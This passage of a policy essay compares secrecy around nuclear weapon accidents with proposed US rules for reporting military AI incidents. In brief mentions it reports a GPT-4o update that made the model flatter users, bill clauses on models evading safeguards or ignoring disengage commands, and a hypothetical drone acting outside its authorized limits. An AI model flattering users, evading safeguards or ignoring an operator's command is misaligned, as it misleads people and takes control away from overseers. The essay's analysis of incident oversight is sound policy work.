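Howard said on a Tuesday that the bomb had been designed to be inert and posed no danger. That Friday the Pentagon sent Japan a four-paragraph report admitting that the bomb had broken up under the water pressure and leaked nuclear material. According to the report, which the Los Angeles Times described in *Lost H-Bomb Leaked Radioactivity but Is Harmless, U.S. Tells Japan*, the material would have sunk quickly into the seabed without harming the environment. That is quite plausible at such a depth, but a reader who had seen the distance change from 500 miles to 80, and the bomb from inert to leaking, had little reason to accept that the leak was harmless.

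More awkwardly, the carrier had been heading to Yokosuka, a Japanese port, according to *Classified Top Secret*, a 1989 article reposted by Proposition One. Bringing nuclear weapons there would have violated an agreement between the United States and Japan, and the Pentagon's report to Japan did not address whether the *Ticonderoga* had done so. In 2010, a panel appointed by the Japanese government found that earlier governments had tacitly allowed visits by ships carrying nuclear weapons.

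Keeping the exact position secret made sense, because the Soviet Union might one day have tried to raise the American bomb, just as the CIA raised part of a Soviet submarine from a similar depth in 1974. But giving the location only as "in the Pacific" would have protected the bomb just as well as the false distance from land, which mainly protected the two governments from Japanese voters.

In the introduction to its 1981 list of nuclear accidents, the Pentagon attributed the missing locations of overseas accidents to "diplomatic considerations". It made exceptions for Palomares and Thule, which were already famous. The list therefore gives only "Overseas Base" as the location of the B-47 that burned after a wheel failure in January 1958. The Center for Defense Information could only guess that this was Sidi Slimane in Morocco. The National Security Archive later published a letter, written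 weeks after the fire by a political adviser at the US European Command, that mentions a nuclear mishap at Sidi Slimane.

### Thule and Denmark's two policies

The Pentagon was more open about the crash at Thule, and the false statements came from an ally. On 21 January 1968 a B-52 with four hydrogen bombs caught fire over Greenland, which belongs to Denmark, and crashed on the sea ice about seven miles from the US air base. The bombs' conventional explosives went off and scattered plutonium. The next day the Pentagon announced that the plane had carried unarmed nuclear weapons.

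Denmark publicly banned nuclear weapons from its territory. According to the State Department's *Editorial Note*, Foreign Minister Hans Tabor declared within hours that there were no nuclear weapons in Greenland and that Denmark assumed American planes were not carrying any over the island. Two hours later Prime Minister Jens Otto Krag said there could be no such flights. US officials understood Danish policy very differently, and the two governments negotiated for four months before reaching a new agreement.

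The possible misunderstanding dated from 1957, when the American ambassador asked an earlier prime minister, H. C. Hansen, whether Denmark wanted to be told if the United States put nuclear weapons in Greenland. Hansen avoided answering. According to Nukestrat's *Denmark's Thulegate*, the Danish government's report on the affair concluded that this gave the Americans a tacit go-ahead.

Danish ministers were still giving false assurances decades later, apparently without knowing it. In June 1995, shortly after meeting US Defense Secretary William Perry, Foreign Minister Niels Helveg Petersen told reporters that there had been no nuclear weapons in Greenland. The US government corrected him by letter, and two weeks after his denial he had to announce that Thule had housed about 50 of them, according to the Copenhagen Post.

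A historical inquiry commissioned by the Danish government found in 1997 that Danish governments in the 1960s had publicly banned nuclear weapons while secretly accepting them, according to Nukestrat's *The investigation*. The researchers had no special access to American archives. Their mandate also stopped at 1968, so they could not examine whether US warships had later brought nuclear weapons into Danish ports. New information about the crash is still coming out. The National Security Archive's *The United States and Greenland* (2025) published documents on the political crisis it caused in Copenhagen.

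Even accurate official statements had become hard to believe by then. Both governments had always said that the crash destroyed all four bombs, but a rumor persisted that one lay intact under the ice. In 2009 the Danish foreign minister asked for another study. Christensen (2009) concluded that no bomb was missing and that the Americans' secret underwater search had been for a weapon part.

The argument that secrecy kept useful information from an adversary is weak here, because the Soviet Union had good reason to assume that bombers near Thule were armed, and it planned accordingly. A better argument is that the alliance needed the base, and an open debate could well have forced Denmark to refuse the flights. But that is an argument for keeping the facts from Danish voters because they might have made the wrong choice, rather than for keeping the facts from the Soviets.

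### Palomares, where secrecy lasted three days

Two years before Thule, another B-52 collided with a tanker over Palomares, a farming village in southern Spain, killing seven airmen. Three hydrogen bombs fell on land and a fourth fell into the sea. The conventional explosives in two of the bombs that hit land went off and spread plutonium over the fields.

The Air Force at first announced a plane crash and did not mention bombs. But hundreds of American servicemen arrived, some with radiation detectors, and walked in lines through the tomato fields. A reporter for United Press International soon worked out what they were looking for. On 20 January 1966, three days after the accident, the Air Force admitted that the bomber had carried unarmed nuclear weapons. It admitted only on 2 March that one was missing, after a fleet of Navy ships had been searching offshore for weeks in full view of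 the coast.

The US Navy recovered the bomb on 7 April and let journalists photograph it the next day. The US government normally would not say whether a nuclear bomb was on a particular airfield, but by then Spain and others wanted proof that the Americans had found this one.

The security argument was stronger here than at Thule. The bomb lay in much shallower water than the one off Okinawa, and a Soviet crew that found it first could have learned a great deal about its design. This justified keeping the Navy's search area secret, but not leaving villagers to walk around the wreckage without knowing about the plutonium.

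Secrecy failed at Palomares mainly because the accident had witnesses. Nobody ashore saw the *Ticonderoga*'s jet roll into the Pacific, and the false distance from land that the Pentagon published stood for eight years. The Department of Defense's public affairs rule for nuclear accidents goes back at least to August 1967, according to the abstract of the department's *Nuclear accident and incident public affairs guidance*. Palomares happened nineteen months before that date and may have prompted the rule. Even under the 2023 version, public confirmation in a case like Palomares would need the Spanish government's consent.

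### Windscale and Kyshtym

In autumn 1957 Britain and the Soviet Union each had a serious accident at a site that made plutonium for bombs. Both governments hid important facts, though on very different scales.

The fire at Windscale, on the coast of northwest England, was public from the start. The reactor's core burned for days in October, and the government banned milk from about 200 square miles of farmland. William Penney, who had led the development of the British bomb, finished an inquiry before the end of the month. He criticized the reactor's instruments and the organization that ran it. Prime Minister Harold Macmillan refused to publish Penney's report and released a shorter account that emphasized the operators' errors more.

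Macmillan was trying to persuade the US Congress to resume sharing nuclear secrets with Britain and wrote in his diary that publishing the report might put this at risk. Congress changed the law in 1958. The full report came out in January 1988, under the rule that opened most government files after 30 years.

Macmillan had no apparent security reason for withholding most of what he did. Inadequate thermometers and unclear lines of responsibility were not weapon secrets, and he worried most about readers in Washington. The secrecy was unfair to the operators, who carried much of the public blame for three decades.

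One omission did relate to weapon design. The reactor also made polonium for the triggers of British bombs, and some of it escaped in the fire. Official estimates of the harm left out the polonium until 1983, when an outside researcher drew attention to it. Government scientists then raised their estimate of eventual cancer deaths from about 20 to just over 30. By then, polonium's use in early bombs had been public knowledge for years.

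The Soviet accident happened eleven days before operators discovered the Windscale fire. The cooling failed in a tank of radioactive waste at a plutonium complex in the Urals, and the waste dried out, overheated and exploded. The accident is named after Kyshtym, the nearest town shown on maps, because maps omitted the closed city beside the plant. A local newspaper explained the glow in the sky as northern lights. Over the next two years, the authorities moved more than 10,000 people out of the contaminated area, mostly without telling them why.

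Zhores Medvedev, an exiled Soviet biologist, mentioned the disaster in *New Scientist* in 1976, assuming that Western experts already knew of it. John Hill, the head of Britain's Atomic Energy Authority, dismissed the story as rubbish. The next year the CIA released documents under the Freedom of Information Act showing that it had received reports of an accident there since about 1959. The Soviet government confirmed the explosion in 1989.

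By the 1960s, the CIA knew more about the accident than most of the people living downwind, but it kept quiet. It had a legitimate reason, since publishing what it knew could have exposed its informants. Ralph Nader, the consumer advocate, suspected that it also wanted to protect the American nuclear industry from bad publicity. The released documents don't show whether he was right.

### Missiles, inspections and submarines since 2014

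The Cold War cases could give the impression that the problem solved itself as archives opened. More recent ones suggest otherwise.

In May 2014 three airmen damaged a Minuteman III nuclear missile while trying to repair it in its silo in Colorado. Repairs cost $1.8 million, just under the $2 million then needed for an accident to be rated Class A. The public learned of the accident in January 2016, when the Associated Press published a short summary that it had spent more than a year requesting. The Air Force had classified the full investigation report, although it normally publishes reports of that type.

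The Air Force may have had good grounds for withholding the details from the public, because an account of how to damage a missile from inside its silo could help a saboteur. But the Associated Press then found that the Air Force had also kept the damage from a team of experts who were reviewing the nuclear force for the defense secretary at the time. The team's job was to find out what was going wrong with the missile crews and their equipment, and the Air Force could have told them about the damage without revealing it to a saboteur.

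In 2017 the Pentagon stopped announcing whether units had passed or failed their nuclear safety and security inspections. It had long kept the details secret but published the overall result. A spokesman for the Joint Chiefs said the change would keep adversaries from learning about weaknesses. That reason has some merit, because an enemy could use a failing grade to decide which base to study. But a public failure also puts pressure on a unit and its commanders. The missile wing at Malmstrom in Montana failed an inspection in 2013, and press coverage of that failure and other lapses that year helped prompt the defense secretary's review.

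Britain publishes something closer to a graded record. The Ministry of Defence sorts events at its nuclear submarine bases into categories from A to D, and ministers give the totals when members of Parliament ask for them. Category A, the most serious, covers an actual or highly possible release of radioactive material into the environment above a set limit.

In 2025 the ministry disclosed that a Category A event had occurred at Faslane, the home of Britain's nuclear-armed submarines, between 1 January and 22 April. It would not describe the event, but said that nobody had been harmed and that there had been no radiological effect on the environment. This was consistent with the grade, since Category A includes both actual releases and near misses. Newspapers could report the most serious grade of nuclear event at a base near Glasgow, but readers could not tell whether it had been a leak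 or a near miss.

Another British disclosure that year concerned Coulport, where the navy stores its warheads. The investigative site The Ferret had spent six years trying to obtain files about the base. The Scottish Information Commissioner, David Hamilton, ordered the release of most of them after finding that releasing them threatened reputations rather than national security. The files showed that old pipes had burst and let slightly radioactive water into Loch Long, and that the environmental regulator blamed poor maintenance. The radiation was too weak to be dangerous, so the secrecy had mainly hidden the base's maintenance problems.

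Britain also became less open in 2017, when the Ministry of Defence stopped publishing annual reports by its internal nuclear safety regulator. The Pentagon withdrew its inspection grades the same year.

### Secrecy and learning inside the weapons program

Keeping an accident from the public doesn't necessarily stop engineers from learning from it. Within weeks of the Goldsboro crash, Sandia's analysts found that the cords had armed the bomb. They urged the rapid completion of a program, already under way, to remove the cords from every bomb of that family. At Windscale the authorities had Penney's full report and never restarted either of the site's two plutonium reactors.

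In some cases secrecy probably made a repair safer. A review of the Polaris A-3 submarine missile found that a knowledgeable crew member could have launched one by tampering with the metal shields around certain circuits. Announcing this before the Navy had fixed it would have been reckless. The Navy proposed changes, but Richard Shay, a civilian official, argued that they were not enough, and the Navy had to spend millions of dollars on better ones, all without publicity. William Stevens of Sandia, whose safety history the National Security Archive published in 2022, even wanted fewer people to see the weapons' manuals, because a potential saboteur could learn too much from them.

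To spread lessons, the Defense Atomic Support Agency wrote its secret list of accidents and incidents for commanders and others with nuclear duties, and planned to add new cases every quarter. But Stevens did not receive the 1967 edition at the time.

Classification caused similar problems later. Stevens wrote the history at the lowest possible level of restriction so that many weapons specialists could read it, but Sandia distributed it at a higher level because of its detail. Stevens then prepared a shorter version, which the Department of Energy also classified as secret. A course on the medical effects of nuclear weapons at a Defense Department institute used an accident history that Reese had compiled from the Pentagon's public releases and press reports. Unless the instructors added material from other files, military doctors in the 1980s learned about Goldsboro from the same few sentences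 that were available to the public.

Secrecy also removed outside pressure, which mattered when insiders disagreed. By the mid-1970s, Sandia's engineers could not show how unsafe some weapons were in a fire or a crash. Senior officials reasoned that no weapon had ever exploded by accident, so they could commission more studies and wait for better designs. The engineers could not take their case to the newspapers without breaking the law.

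Publicity helped bring about restrictions on the W69, a warhead on missiles carried by B-52s. Pentagon and Department of Energy officials had dodged questions about its safety for years. Around 1989 Senator John Glenn took an interest, the directors of the weapons laboratories testified to Congress, and *The Washington Post* reported on the problem. By the end of 1990 Defense Secretary Dick Cheney had permanently banned crews from loading the missiles onto alert bombers in peacetime.

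## What counts as an AI incident in the armed forces

Senator Glenn could question the Pentagon about the W69 because both sides knew which warhead they meant and what a fire might do to it. With military AI, Congress is still deciding which events it wants to hear about. Members introduced several bills on the subject in 2026, and they differ on who must report, how soon, and what should happen next.

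The ambulance and drone examples provide three events that show where the definitions differ:

- The fatal strike: the operator accepts the false label, and the crew fires on the ambulance and kills the people inside.
- The rejected label: the operator sees the red cross and rejects the target.
- The runaway drone: the faulty update sends a $5,000 drone with a dummy warhead after a family's car.

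### The OECD definitions

Outside the military, governments often start from the definitions of the OECD, a group of mostly wealthy democracies. Perset and Aranda (2024) set these out in *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms*, after a review of more than 30 existing standards, frameworks and laws. The definitions differ mainly in whether harm has already happened.

An AI incident is an event in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system directly or indirectly leads to harm. The harm can be an injury, a disruption of critical infrastructure, a violation of human rights or certain other legal rights, or damage to property, communities or the environment. A serious incident involves a more severe form of one of these harms, such as a death. A disaster is a serious incident that disrupts a whole community or society and may exceed its capacity to cope.

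A hazard is anything that could plausibly lead to an incident, and a serious hazard could plausibly lead to a serious incident or a disaster. Both the OECD and the Marine Corps count near misses as hazards.

Under these definitions, the fatal strike is a serious incident because indirect harm counts, even though the operator made the final decision. The rejected label is a serious hazard. The runaway drone is an ordinary incident because its own destruction counts as property damage, and also a serious hazard because it could have killed the family. A count of incidents alone would include the drone only for its $5,000 loss and would omit the ambulance that the operator spared.

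The definitions don't exempt armed forces. They cover harm from the use of an AI system as well as from its malfunction, and they don't require the harm to be unintended. Under a literal reading, every strike that kills an enemy soldier with the help of targeting software is a serious AI incident. In a campaign on the scale of the Iran war, a force could have hundreds of these a week, and in nearly all of them the software would have done what its users wanted.

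The OECD lets each jurisdiction decide which incidents to cover, so a defense ministry could limit its list to unintended harm. The OECD based its definition of a serious incident on the one then proposed for the EU AI Act, but the act doesn't apply to systems used exclusively for military purposes.

The OECD clarifies that a "series of events" can count as one incident and that several small incidents can add up to a serious one. This would be useful to an armed force. If 40 drones with the same bad update crashed one at a time, an analyst could treat the crashes as one serious incident instead of 40 Class E mishaps.

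### The House bill's six tests

The U.S. House of Representatives' *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), or H.R. 8800, is the annual bill that sets defense policy. The version that the House Armed Services Committee reported on 15 June would create a Pentagon program for AI incidents and vulnerabilities. An event is a "covered AI incident" if an AI system does any of these things:

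- causes unintended operational, safety or security harm
- operates outside its authorized parameters or its approved safety, legal or mission limits
- materially degrades mission performance or reliability, in real use or in a realistic test
- fails to respond when an operator tells it to disengage
- operates in a way that could foreseeably have caused significant unintended harm
- operates in a way that "raises concerns regarding system control and autonomy"

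The word "unintended" keeps ordinary strikes from counting as incidents, but it also leaves a gap. If planners accept that a strike will probably kill two bystanders, and it does, the software has arguably caused no unintended harm, even if it proposed the target.

The bill uses a 2020 law's definition of AI, which covers systems that make predictions or recommendations as well as decisions. A decision-support system like Maven therefore counts, even though it does not fire weapons.

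All three events qualify. The ambulance strike meets the fifth test because a false label on a targeting screen can foreseeably get someone killed, even though a lawyer could argue that the operator, not the software, caused the deaths. The rejected label meets the same test. The runaway drone qualifies because it operated outside its authorized parameters. It is unclear whether it also failed to respond to a disengage command, since the radio link was down and no command could have reached it.

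The bill treats flaws separately from events. A "covered AI vulnerability" is an exploitable weakness or systemic issue that could affect a mission, compromise a system, create a safety risk or lead to unauthorized behavior. If engineers discovered the ambulance problem by reading the code, it would probably be a vulnerability. A near miss counts as an incident under the House bill but as a hazard under the OECD's definitions. An allied force that used the OECD's terms could therefore report far fewer incidents, even if it had the same experience with the same software.

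The bill requires "prompt" reporting but sets no deadline in hours or days. Reports would go to an official designated by the defense secretary, but the bill leaves the secretary to decide who has to send them. The nuclear codes specify both the deadline and who must report. Until the Pentagon writes its own rules, an operator and a commander could each reasonably assume the other would report the false label.

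### Protection for people who report

Under the House bill, service members, civilian employees, contractors and subcontractors could report through a protected channel. If someone reported in good faith, the Pentagon could not punish them "on the basis of that report alone".

That phrase limits the protection a good deal. The clause protects an operator who approved a false target from punishment for reporting the mistake, but not from punishment for the approval. In the inequality R < p × C, it removes one part of R and leaves what is probably the larger part. NASA's aviation system goes further by offering limited immunity for the mistake itself.

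The clause also binds only the department. A contractor that fired an engineer for reporting a flaw would not violate it, though other whistleblower laws might apply.

### Sorting by response

Once a report arrives, the designated official would have to classify it by whether it needs a response across the whole department, within one program, or only locally. For department-wide and program-level cases, the official would coordinate whatever fixes the secretary considers appropriate, such as retesting or limits on deployment. Only department-wide cases would require a written plan and a check that any fixes in it are in place before the system continues in operational use.

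These categories measure how widely a fix must be applied, which can be very different from how severe the event was. The fatal strike and the rejected label come from the same mistake in the same software. Every copy needs the same repair, so both events belong in the same category, although people died in only one. If all the services use the software, both events are department-wide.

The faulty update affects one drone program, so it is a program-level matter. The bill would therefore require a verified fix after an operator rejected a bad label, but not after an armed drone of the same type chased a family down a public road. The official could still ground the other 1,999 drones, but the bill wouldn't require it.

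The scale of the response and the severity of the harm can differ just as much in more ordinary cases. If a chatbot on GenAI.mil gives everyone the wrong form number for a leave request, the error could need a department-wide correction, even though the worst result might be some delayed leave. If one unit loads the wrong map into a robot and the robot crushes a soldier, the response may be local.

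Sorting incidents by response shows people what to do next, whereas a Class A label doesn't show whether thousands of other copies have the same defect. But the response categories are a poor record of danger. The annual report to Congress would give the number of reports in each category, and ten department-wide cases could mean that an AI gave ten wrong form numbers or that ten ambulance crews died. A force that wanted to track both response and danger would have to record severity separately.

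The official would also have to choose a category before knowing much. A death is usually obvious within hours, but somebody has to examine the software to find out whether a fault is shared. Putting a targeting system in the top category during a war could mean suspending it, so an official under pressure from commanders would have a good reason to call the problem program-level.

Another section of the bill would require the Pentagon to report on its autonomous warfare programs every 180 days for two years. The reports would include the average time it takes to develop, test and deploy software patches to systems in the field, which would at least show how long a suspension might last.

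### Senator Kelly's incident repository

The U.S. Senate's *Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act of 2026* (2026), which Senator Mark Kelly introduced on 4 June, deals mainly with human control over autonomous weapons. It would also create a central repository for incidents involving those weapons and any other AI the department uses.

Unlike the House bill, it explicitly includes near misses. Units would have to report malfunctions that affect the use of force, unintended or anomalous weapon behavior, failures in how people and machines interact that weaken an operator's control, and other safety events the secretary adds. They would also have to report any case where a system selected or engaged a target contrary to the commander's intent or the rules of engagement, "regardless of whether engagement was ultimately executed".

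This last clause fits the rejected label almost perfectly. The software selected an ambulance, and the unit has to report it even though nobody fired. The wrong selection is enough to require a report under Kelly's bill, whereas under the House bill somebody must first judge that the error could foreseeably have caused significant harm.

The clause depends on knowing what the commander intended. When a force strikes hundreds of targets a day, commanders may have had no view on most of them until the software proposed them. An ambulance is an easy case because no commander would have wanted it on the target list. A warehouse that turns out to hold furniture is harder, since the commander may have meant to hit whatever the software identified as a depot.

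The bill is also clearer about targets that software wrongly selects than about targets it misses. Suppose the software labels a missile launcher an ambulance, and the launcher later kills a dozen soldiers. The unit could report this as a malfunction, but the clause on target selection wouldn't apply, because the software selected nothing. The House test for degraded mission performance fits this case better.

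The runaway drone would count as unintended weapon behavior, but the bill's testing requirement wouldn't have covered it. The bill requires the Pentagon's test director to certify some autonomous weapons before fielding and to retest them after significant software updates. This applies only to weapons that can select and engage targets without human supervision. The drone was supposed to follow a vehicle that its operator picked, so it wouldn't have needed certification. The bill therefore wouldn't have required anyone to test the faulty update before installing it, even though the update made the drone behave like an autonomous weapon.

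Kelly's bill would require systems to keep records of target data, decision logic and operator actions, as far as practicable. The House program appears to take such records for granted. They could show when an operator working alone at a screen rejects a target, which otherwise leaves no trace. But the records only have to be good enough for "post-engagement review", so a program office could argue that it need not keep them when nobody fires.

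The bill sets no reporting deadline and no categories of response. It would require the Pentagon to follow aviation safety reporting systems as far as practicable, and it would let operators raise concerns about reliability or poor interfaces "without fear of reprisal". That provision doesn't mention the contractors' engineers, who may know more about the software than the operators do.

### What Congress would learn

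Under the House bill, the congressional defense committees would receive an annual report from 2027 to 2031. The main report would be unclassified, with an optional classified annex. It would cover the number of reports in each category, trends, recurring risks and corrective actions.

The report would describe an individual incident only if it killed or injured a member of the Army, Navy, Marine Corps, Air Force or Space Force. For each of these incidents, the Pentagon would have to give the date and time, the system involved, the cause and the remedy. A soldier's finger broken by a robot's gripper would therefore get a full description, while a strike that killed foreign civilians in an ambulance could appear only as part of a total.

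Kelly's bill would provide a classified briefing at least twice a year on trends, systemic risks and corrective actions. It would also create an office for civilian harm, which would coordinate investigations and report regularly to Congress. The office's work would cover the deaths in the ambulance, but Congress might have to combine the office's reports with the briefings to connect those deaths to the software.

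### Deadlines for large AI contractors

A bill from Senators Jim Banks and Kirsten Gillibrand, the Insider Threat Reporting and Security Guidance Act of 2026, would put the duty on companies instead of military units. It would cover companies with Pentagon AI deals worth $100 million or more, subject to some other conditions. Vincent reported that the Pentagon would have 180 days to write the regulations.

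A company would have 72 hours to report a national security incident, such as the theft of a model, starting when it discovers the incident. It would have seven days to report a material vulnerability in a model, or worrying behavior by it, starting only when it discovers that the issue is material. A company could find in March that its model confuses ambulances with launchers, take until June to decide whether that was material, and still report on time.

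At least every 90 days, companies would have to certify that their information was still accurate and complete. They would also have to disclose past cases in which a model evaded its safeguards or acted without a prompt. This disclosure requirement is the bill's most useful addition, since such cases can occur in a company's own tests, where no soldier would see them.

The bill is much less useful for the three invented events. After the fatal strike, the evidence would be on a classified military network, and the company that supplied the model might not hear about it. The company is even less likely to hear about the rejected label. The runaway drone's manufacturer would have to file a report only if it had other large AI contracts, because 2,000 drones at $5,000 each cost $10 million, a tenth of the threshold.

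The two sponsors described the bill differently. Banks emphasized insider threats and the theft of technology, while Gillibrand warned that the Pentagon was deploying powerful AI without basic guardrails. The title and the shorter deadline fit Banks's concern better.

| Definition | Fatal strike | Rejected label | Runaway drone |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OECD | Serious incident | Serious hazard | Incident and serious hazard |
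| House bill | Covered incident | Covered incident | Covered incident |
| House response category | Department-wide, if all services use the software | The same | Program-level |
| Kelly's bill | Reportable | Reportable | Reportable |
| Banks-Gillibrand bill | Only if a covered company learns of the fault and finds it material | The same | Probably not reportable |

Only the OECD distinguishes a strike that killed people from a label that an operator rejected. The House and Kelly bills would improve on the mishap classes by collecting reports of both, but they would let the Pentagon decide how much worse one was than the other.

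### The objection that the definitions are too broad

Industry lawyers objected to the House program as soon as it appeared. Wiley Rein's *New AI Incident Reporting Program Proposed For DOD* (2026) called the definitions in the May draft "incredibly broad" and complained that they covered undefined "harms" as well as cyber incidents. The law firm, which advises businesses on government contracts, also said it was unclear who would have to report. It suggested that contractors might hesitate to show the government unfinished models if every flaw could be reportable.

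Wiley Rein's summary of the May draft mentions harm, foreseeable harm, breaches of guardrails and degraded performance, but not ignored disengage commands or "concerns" about control and autonomy. So the committee probably added those last two tests in June.

The test about ignored commands is narrow and easy to apply, but the test about concerns is harder to apply because it doesn't specify whose concerns count or how serious they must be. A nervous user could report a chatbot for sounding too confident, while a self-assured officer could decide that a drone's odd behavior raised no concerns. Wiley Rein's complaint seems right about this kind of wording.

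This objection is weaker against the test for foreseeable harm, which is also broad but is the one that covers the rejected label. Limiting the program to actual harm would make compliance easier but would exclude most of the warnings. It would be better to keep the broad definition and match the required response to the severity of the incident, so that a trivial error needs only a line in a log.

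The worry about unfinished models has some merit, because the Pentagon would learn less if companies showed it only polished ones. But the argument also supports stronger protection for those who report. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Letter to Congress on the Fiscal Year 2027 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026) asks Congress to extend through 2035 a 2015 law that shields companies from lawsuits over cyber threat information they voluntarily share. Businesses evidently accept reporting more readily when they have that kind of protection, and the House AI program promises contractors much less.

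### What Directive 3000.09 already requires

The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, reissued in January 2023, requires autonomous weapons to allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The services must test the weapons realistically, and senior officials must review most of them before development and again before fielding.

The directive even covers the runaway drone's fault. If an uncrewed system that relies on an operator to pick targets loses communications, its design must prevent it from selecting and engaging new targets. The faulty update broke this rule. But the directive mainly sets conditions for building and approving weapons. It has no graded incident categories or reporting deadline, so a unit could discover that its drones had violated the policy and find no guidance there on how urgently to alert anyone.

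The directive also applies to weapon systems, which leaves software like Maven outside it or at its edge. The House Armed Services Committee's *H.R. 8800—National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027*, a summary and draft text from one of its subcommittees, has a section that would require the Pentagon to revise the directive and related policies. The new rules would also cover AI that recommends or "materially influence[s]" decisions about using force, and would require audits and quick rechecks of systems. The preceding section would create a framework to get new AI models onto the Pentagon's networks faster, which would give the people doing those checks more work.

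In October 2026 the Government Accountability Office found that the office charged since 2022 with overseeing the military's responsible use of AI was struggling to keep up. As of February, the office had filled only three of its 10 authorized positions (Oliverio, 2026, *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions*).

The House bill doesn't require the secretary to give the incident program to that office. Whoever runs it would have to standardize reports, look for trends and recurring failures, and issue alerts. Three people could not do this properly for the whole department, even if very few of its chatbot users reported anything.

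### Where the bills stood in December 2026

The House passed its defense bill on 22 July by 216 votes to 212. Lee (2026), in *House Passes $1.15 Trillion Defense Spending Bill*, attributed the narrow margin to Democrats' opposition to the war in Iran. Senate Democrats had blocked their chamber's version the week before for the same reason. House Republicans had also arranged to attach a disputed voter identification bill. The AI incident program was therefore held up by disputes unrelated to it.

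The U.S. Senate's counterpart, *An original bill to authorize appropriations for fiscal year 2027* (2026), or S. 4784, came out of the Senate Armed Services Committee on the same day in June as the House committee's text. Negotiators were still reconciling the two in early October, when the U.S. Chamber of Commerce sent its letter.

On 3 December Senate Majority Leader John Thune said that the defense bill had "come together" and could pass if attached to another bill. That day he took a procedural step toward a year-end package that would combine it with money to keep the government open after 11 December (Rosenberg and Rainey, 2026, *Lawmakers Eye Year-End Megabill to Avert Shutdown, Fund Military*). Leaders had not yet released the text of a deal, so the public did not know whether the incident program, its six tests or its protections were still in the bill.

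Any of these proposals that fail to pass will expire when the new Congress meets on 3 January 2027, and supporters will have to introduce them again.

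## Where AI failures differ from nuclear accidents

If Congress does create an AI incident program, the Pentagon will have to work out most of the details itself, and the nuclear flagwords are an obvious model. The case for copying them is an argument by analogy, and it starts from four premises about nuclear weapons:

1. The weapons are few, and somebody keeps count of every one.
2. An accident has a clear start, so a reporting clock can run from it.
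3. Investigators can trace the cause to a part, a person or a procedure.
4. Any event that involves a nuclear weapon is serious enough to justify waking a senior officer.

If nuclear accidents have these four features, a few code words, one command center and a deadline in minutes can cover nearly everything that matters. The same design would suit AI if AI failures had them too.

The premises are much less true of AI than of nuclear weapons, though they aren't perfectly true of nuclear weapons either. At Minot, nobody noticed for hours that six warheads were missing. A Sandia investigator needed seven months to find the loose nut that had caused four hydrogen bombs to become armed. The Pentagon's secret 1967 list also includes many minor handling errors.

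### Counting copies

The US government counted 3,748 warheads in its stockpile in September 2023. Maven is harder to count because it is one product with more than 100,000 users and has contained several models. If Maven mislabels an ambulance on one screen, the unit that failed could be that screen, one model or the whole product.

Two accidents with the Patriot, the US Army's main air defense system, show why a failure rate needs a denominator. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriot batteries shot down a British Tornado on 22 March and a US Navy F/A-18 on 2 April, killing three airmen. The Patriot followed rules that engineers had programmed, so it wasn't AI in today's usual sense. But it identified incoming objects for its crew and left them little time to question the result, and the AI Incident Database includes a report on the second shootdown.

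*Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007), a study for the Army Research Laboratory, counted 11 engagements by US Patriot units in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Nine were against Iraqi missiles and two were against friendly aircraft, an error rate of 18%. The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the defense secretary, based its estimate on the number of flights instead. Coalition aircraft flew 41,000 sorties near about 60 Patriot units. If every unit had tracked every flight, there would have been 2.46 million chances to mistake a friendly aircraft for a missile, and two shootdowns would be an error rate of less than one in a million. The true number of chances was smaller, but the board put it in the millions.

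Both calculations are reasonable, but someone who saw only the 18% would want to switch the system off, while someone shown just the one in a million might decide it was safe enough. Calculating either figure requires a record of how often people used the system as well as a list of incidents.

The Patriot is also an example of a shared fault in a weapon. According to the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), the Patriot's computer used very broad criteria to identify anti-radiation missiles, which home in on radars. Engineers had based the criteria on missiles from all over the world instead of those that Iraq was likely to have, and a Tornado descending to its base met the criteria. Any other battery with the same criteria could have misidentified an aircraft on a similar path.

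Nuclear weapons can have shared faults too, such as the B27 safety device that radio signals could trigger. But those bombs could sit in safe storage while engineers replaced the part. An army at war may have no replacement for its targeting software. A software update can also put a new fault in every copy overnight.

### Failures with no clear start

On 25 February 1991, during the Gulf War, an Iraqi Scud missile hit a barracks in Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, and killed 28 Americans. The Patriot battery that should have defended them never fired. A US audit quoted in The Register (2004) blamed a software problem.

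The Patriot's clock counted in tenths of a second. One tenth has no exact form in binary, so the computer cut it short by about 0.000000095 seconds each time. The battery had been running for about 100 hours, or 3.6 million tenths of a second, so the total error was:

3,600,000 × 0.000000095 ≈ 0.34 seconds

A Scud travels more than half a kilometer in that time. The radar therefore searched the wrong part of the sky, found nothing, and treated the first detection as a false alarm.

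It's hard to say whether this failure began when a programmer wrote the code, when the crew switched the battery on, or when the error grew large enough to matter. A 15-minute reporting clock could sensibly start only at the explosion, when it was too late to help anyone in the barracks. The Army had already written a correction, which reached Dhahran the next day.

Everyone noticed the Scud strike, but an error in a decision-support system may go unnoticed because the people who act on it believe it. Air Force Times cites Pentagon data from 2024 in which Maven identified objects correctly about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts. Maven's rate fell below 30% in conditions such as poor visibility. These figures are too old to describe the current system, but they illustrate the problem. At the overall rates, the software would have mislabeled about 400 of every 1,000 objects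 and analysts about 160, so an analyst checking the software's labels would probably have accepted some of the wrong ones. A strike based on one of those labels may be recorded as a success.

An update can also cause a failure that is spread across many answers. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) describes an update to OpenAI's GPT-4o model on 25 April 2025 that made it flatter users and agree with them too readily. OpenAI concluded that several changes, each of which had looked like an improvement, may have caused the problem in combination. The update had an exact date, but no single answer could be identified as the accident. If an officer's planning assistant changed in the same way, the officer would see a run of agreeable answers and might conclude that the plan was good.

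Even a small edit can have this effect. In May 2025, xAI's Grok chatbot began bringing up an alleged white genocide in South Africa in unrelated conversations. The company traced this to a change in the system prompt, the instructions a developer puts in front of every conversation. Someone investigating such a failure needs to know which model answered and what instructions it had at the time. The Sandia investigator could find the loose nut after seven months because it was still in the aircraft, but a company may have replaced the faulty model by the time anyone asks about it.

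### People and software in the same accident

The inquiries into the two Patriot shootdowns had extensive evidence, including wreckage and witnesses, but could not reduce the accidents to one cause.

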